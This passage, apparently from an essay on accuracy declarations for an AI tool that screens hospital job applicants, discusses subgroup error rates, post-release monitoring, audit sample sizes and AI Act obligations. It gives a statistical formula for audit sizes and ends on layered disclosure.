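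A reader cannot tell from the overall recall of 85% that the tool rejects a quarter of the suitable applicants who trained abroad, twice the rate for those who trained in Germany. The interval for the foreign-trained group is wide because the panel would have interviewed only 60 of them, so the firm should test the tool on more such applicants before it says how large the difference is.

The 12% is only what these five people achieved with ten tries. If the declaration doesn't state what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had, a buyer might take 12% as the most that dishonest applicants could achieve. The declaration also needs a line on excluded uses, because a language model will usually produce a recommendation for an excluded application, such as a surgeon's, and it will look just like the others.

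The last line specifies a result that would count against the figure. This keeps the firm from defending the figure whatever the audit shows, and keeps either side from changing the limit after seeing it.

### Monitoring after release

The hospital can detect some changes without knowing the right answer for any applicant. It can track its applicants' occupations, languages and countries of training, how often the tool recommends an interview in each group, and how often recruiters overrule it. In the firm's test, the tool recommended 330 of 1,200 applicants, or 27.5%. At that rate, a hospital with 400 applications a month would see about 110 recommendations, and chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 18.

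A month with 150 recommendations is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the tool has become worse, because the hospital may have attracted better applicants. The tool could also start choosing the wrong people while still recommending the usual number.

If the hospital runs the same old applications through the tool every week, any change in the results comes from the tool, not the applicants. Paul and Nandy describe a chatbot for regulated advice whose operator rebuilt its collection of reference documents every week. On a fixed set of 500 questions, three rebuilds over six weeks raised the hallucination rate from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, and nobody updated the documentation. But a fixed set of applications can't be used to detect changes in how new applicants write, so the hospital also needs to audit recent applications.

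Recruiters again have to judge the audited applications before they see the tool's recommendations, and the random sample has to include applicants the tool rejected, since nobody would otherwise discover the suitable ones it missed. If p₀ is the declared agreement and p₁ the lower level the hospital wants to detect, the approximate number of cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

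The constant 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 250. The specimen requires 300 cases and sets the limit at 262 agreements, or 87.3%. With that limit, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% if agreement is still 90%, and the chance of detecting a fall to 85% is about 85%.

The number of audited cases matters much more than their share of the total. The chatbot's operator reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, a share of 0.4% that Paul and Nandy's software flagged as far too low. But 50 random answers a day make 250 in five days, which is enough to detect a lasting five-point fall if the reviewers judge reliably. This rate of review would be too slow for a fault that does serious harm on its first day.

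The hospital has a harder time because its recruiters can't judge 50 extra applications every day. At 25 a month, they would need a year to judge 300. Detecting the same fall among foreign-trained applicants alone requires about 250 cases from that group, or 1,000 random applications if the group makes up a quarter of the total. Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a year of monthly audits has a 46% chance of at least one, so an alarm should lead to a second sample before anybody withdraws the tool.

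Ten hospitals that each audited 30 applications could combine their results into a sample of 300, much as the fuel data combines readings from millions of cars. Schnurr recommends that deployers report problems to the provider, and that the provider describe them in the instructions for all its customers. The firm would still have to publish each hospital's result where it can, because a good average could hide one hospital where the tool works badly.

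Under the AI Act, the hospital must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. The provider must also run its own monitoring after sale. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to settle in advance who receives an alert, in what order, and what happens to new decisions in the meantime. It is unclear whether a fall from 90% to 85% would count as a "risk" under the Act, which is a good reason to agree on a limit in the contract. The hospital could suspend automatic recommendations at that limit, and the provider could have two weeks to find the cause.

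### Will anybody read it?

A manager who buys dozens of software products a year may not read nine lines about each, let alone a test report. A long declaration can even make matters worse if it protects the seller legally while customers still remember only the 90% figure.

The usual reply is to present the information in layers, with one sentence at the top, then the full table, then the test report for specialists. Fuel consumption already works roughly this way, with a figure for buyers, a published test procedure and a public dataset for researchers. But a plug-in hybrid buyer who sees only the official figure is still misled, even though the dataset exposes the gap between official and real-world consumption.

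The top sentence therefore has to be fair on its own. The firm could write: "Agrees with recruiters on 90% of applications for nursing, portering and radiography at German hospitals, but rejects about one in seven suitable applicants, and one in four of those trained abroad." That is short enough for a brochure. Moving the result for foreign-trained applicants to the second layer would shorten the sentence but hide the fact most likely to change how recruiters use the tool.

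Software can enforce some of the conditions so that nobody has to remember them. The tool could refuse to process a surgeon's application, display a warning beside one from a foreign-trained nurse, and stop running if the language model's version no longer matches the declaration. People would still have to read about the limits that software can't detect, such as the difference between agreeing with recruiters and choosing good employees.

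Only testing can show whether a layered declaration improves hospitals' decisions. The firm could easily test its own by showing the top sentence to 20 recruiters and asking how accurate they expect the tool to be for a surgeon. If most of them answer 90%, the sentence needs rewriting.
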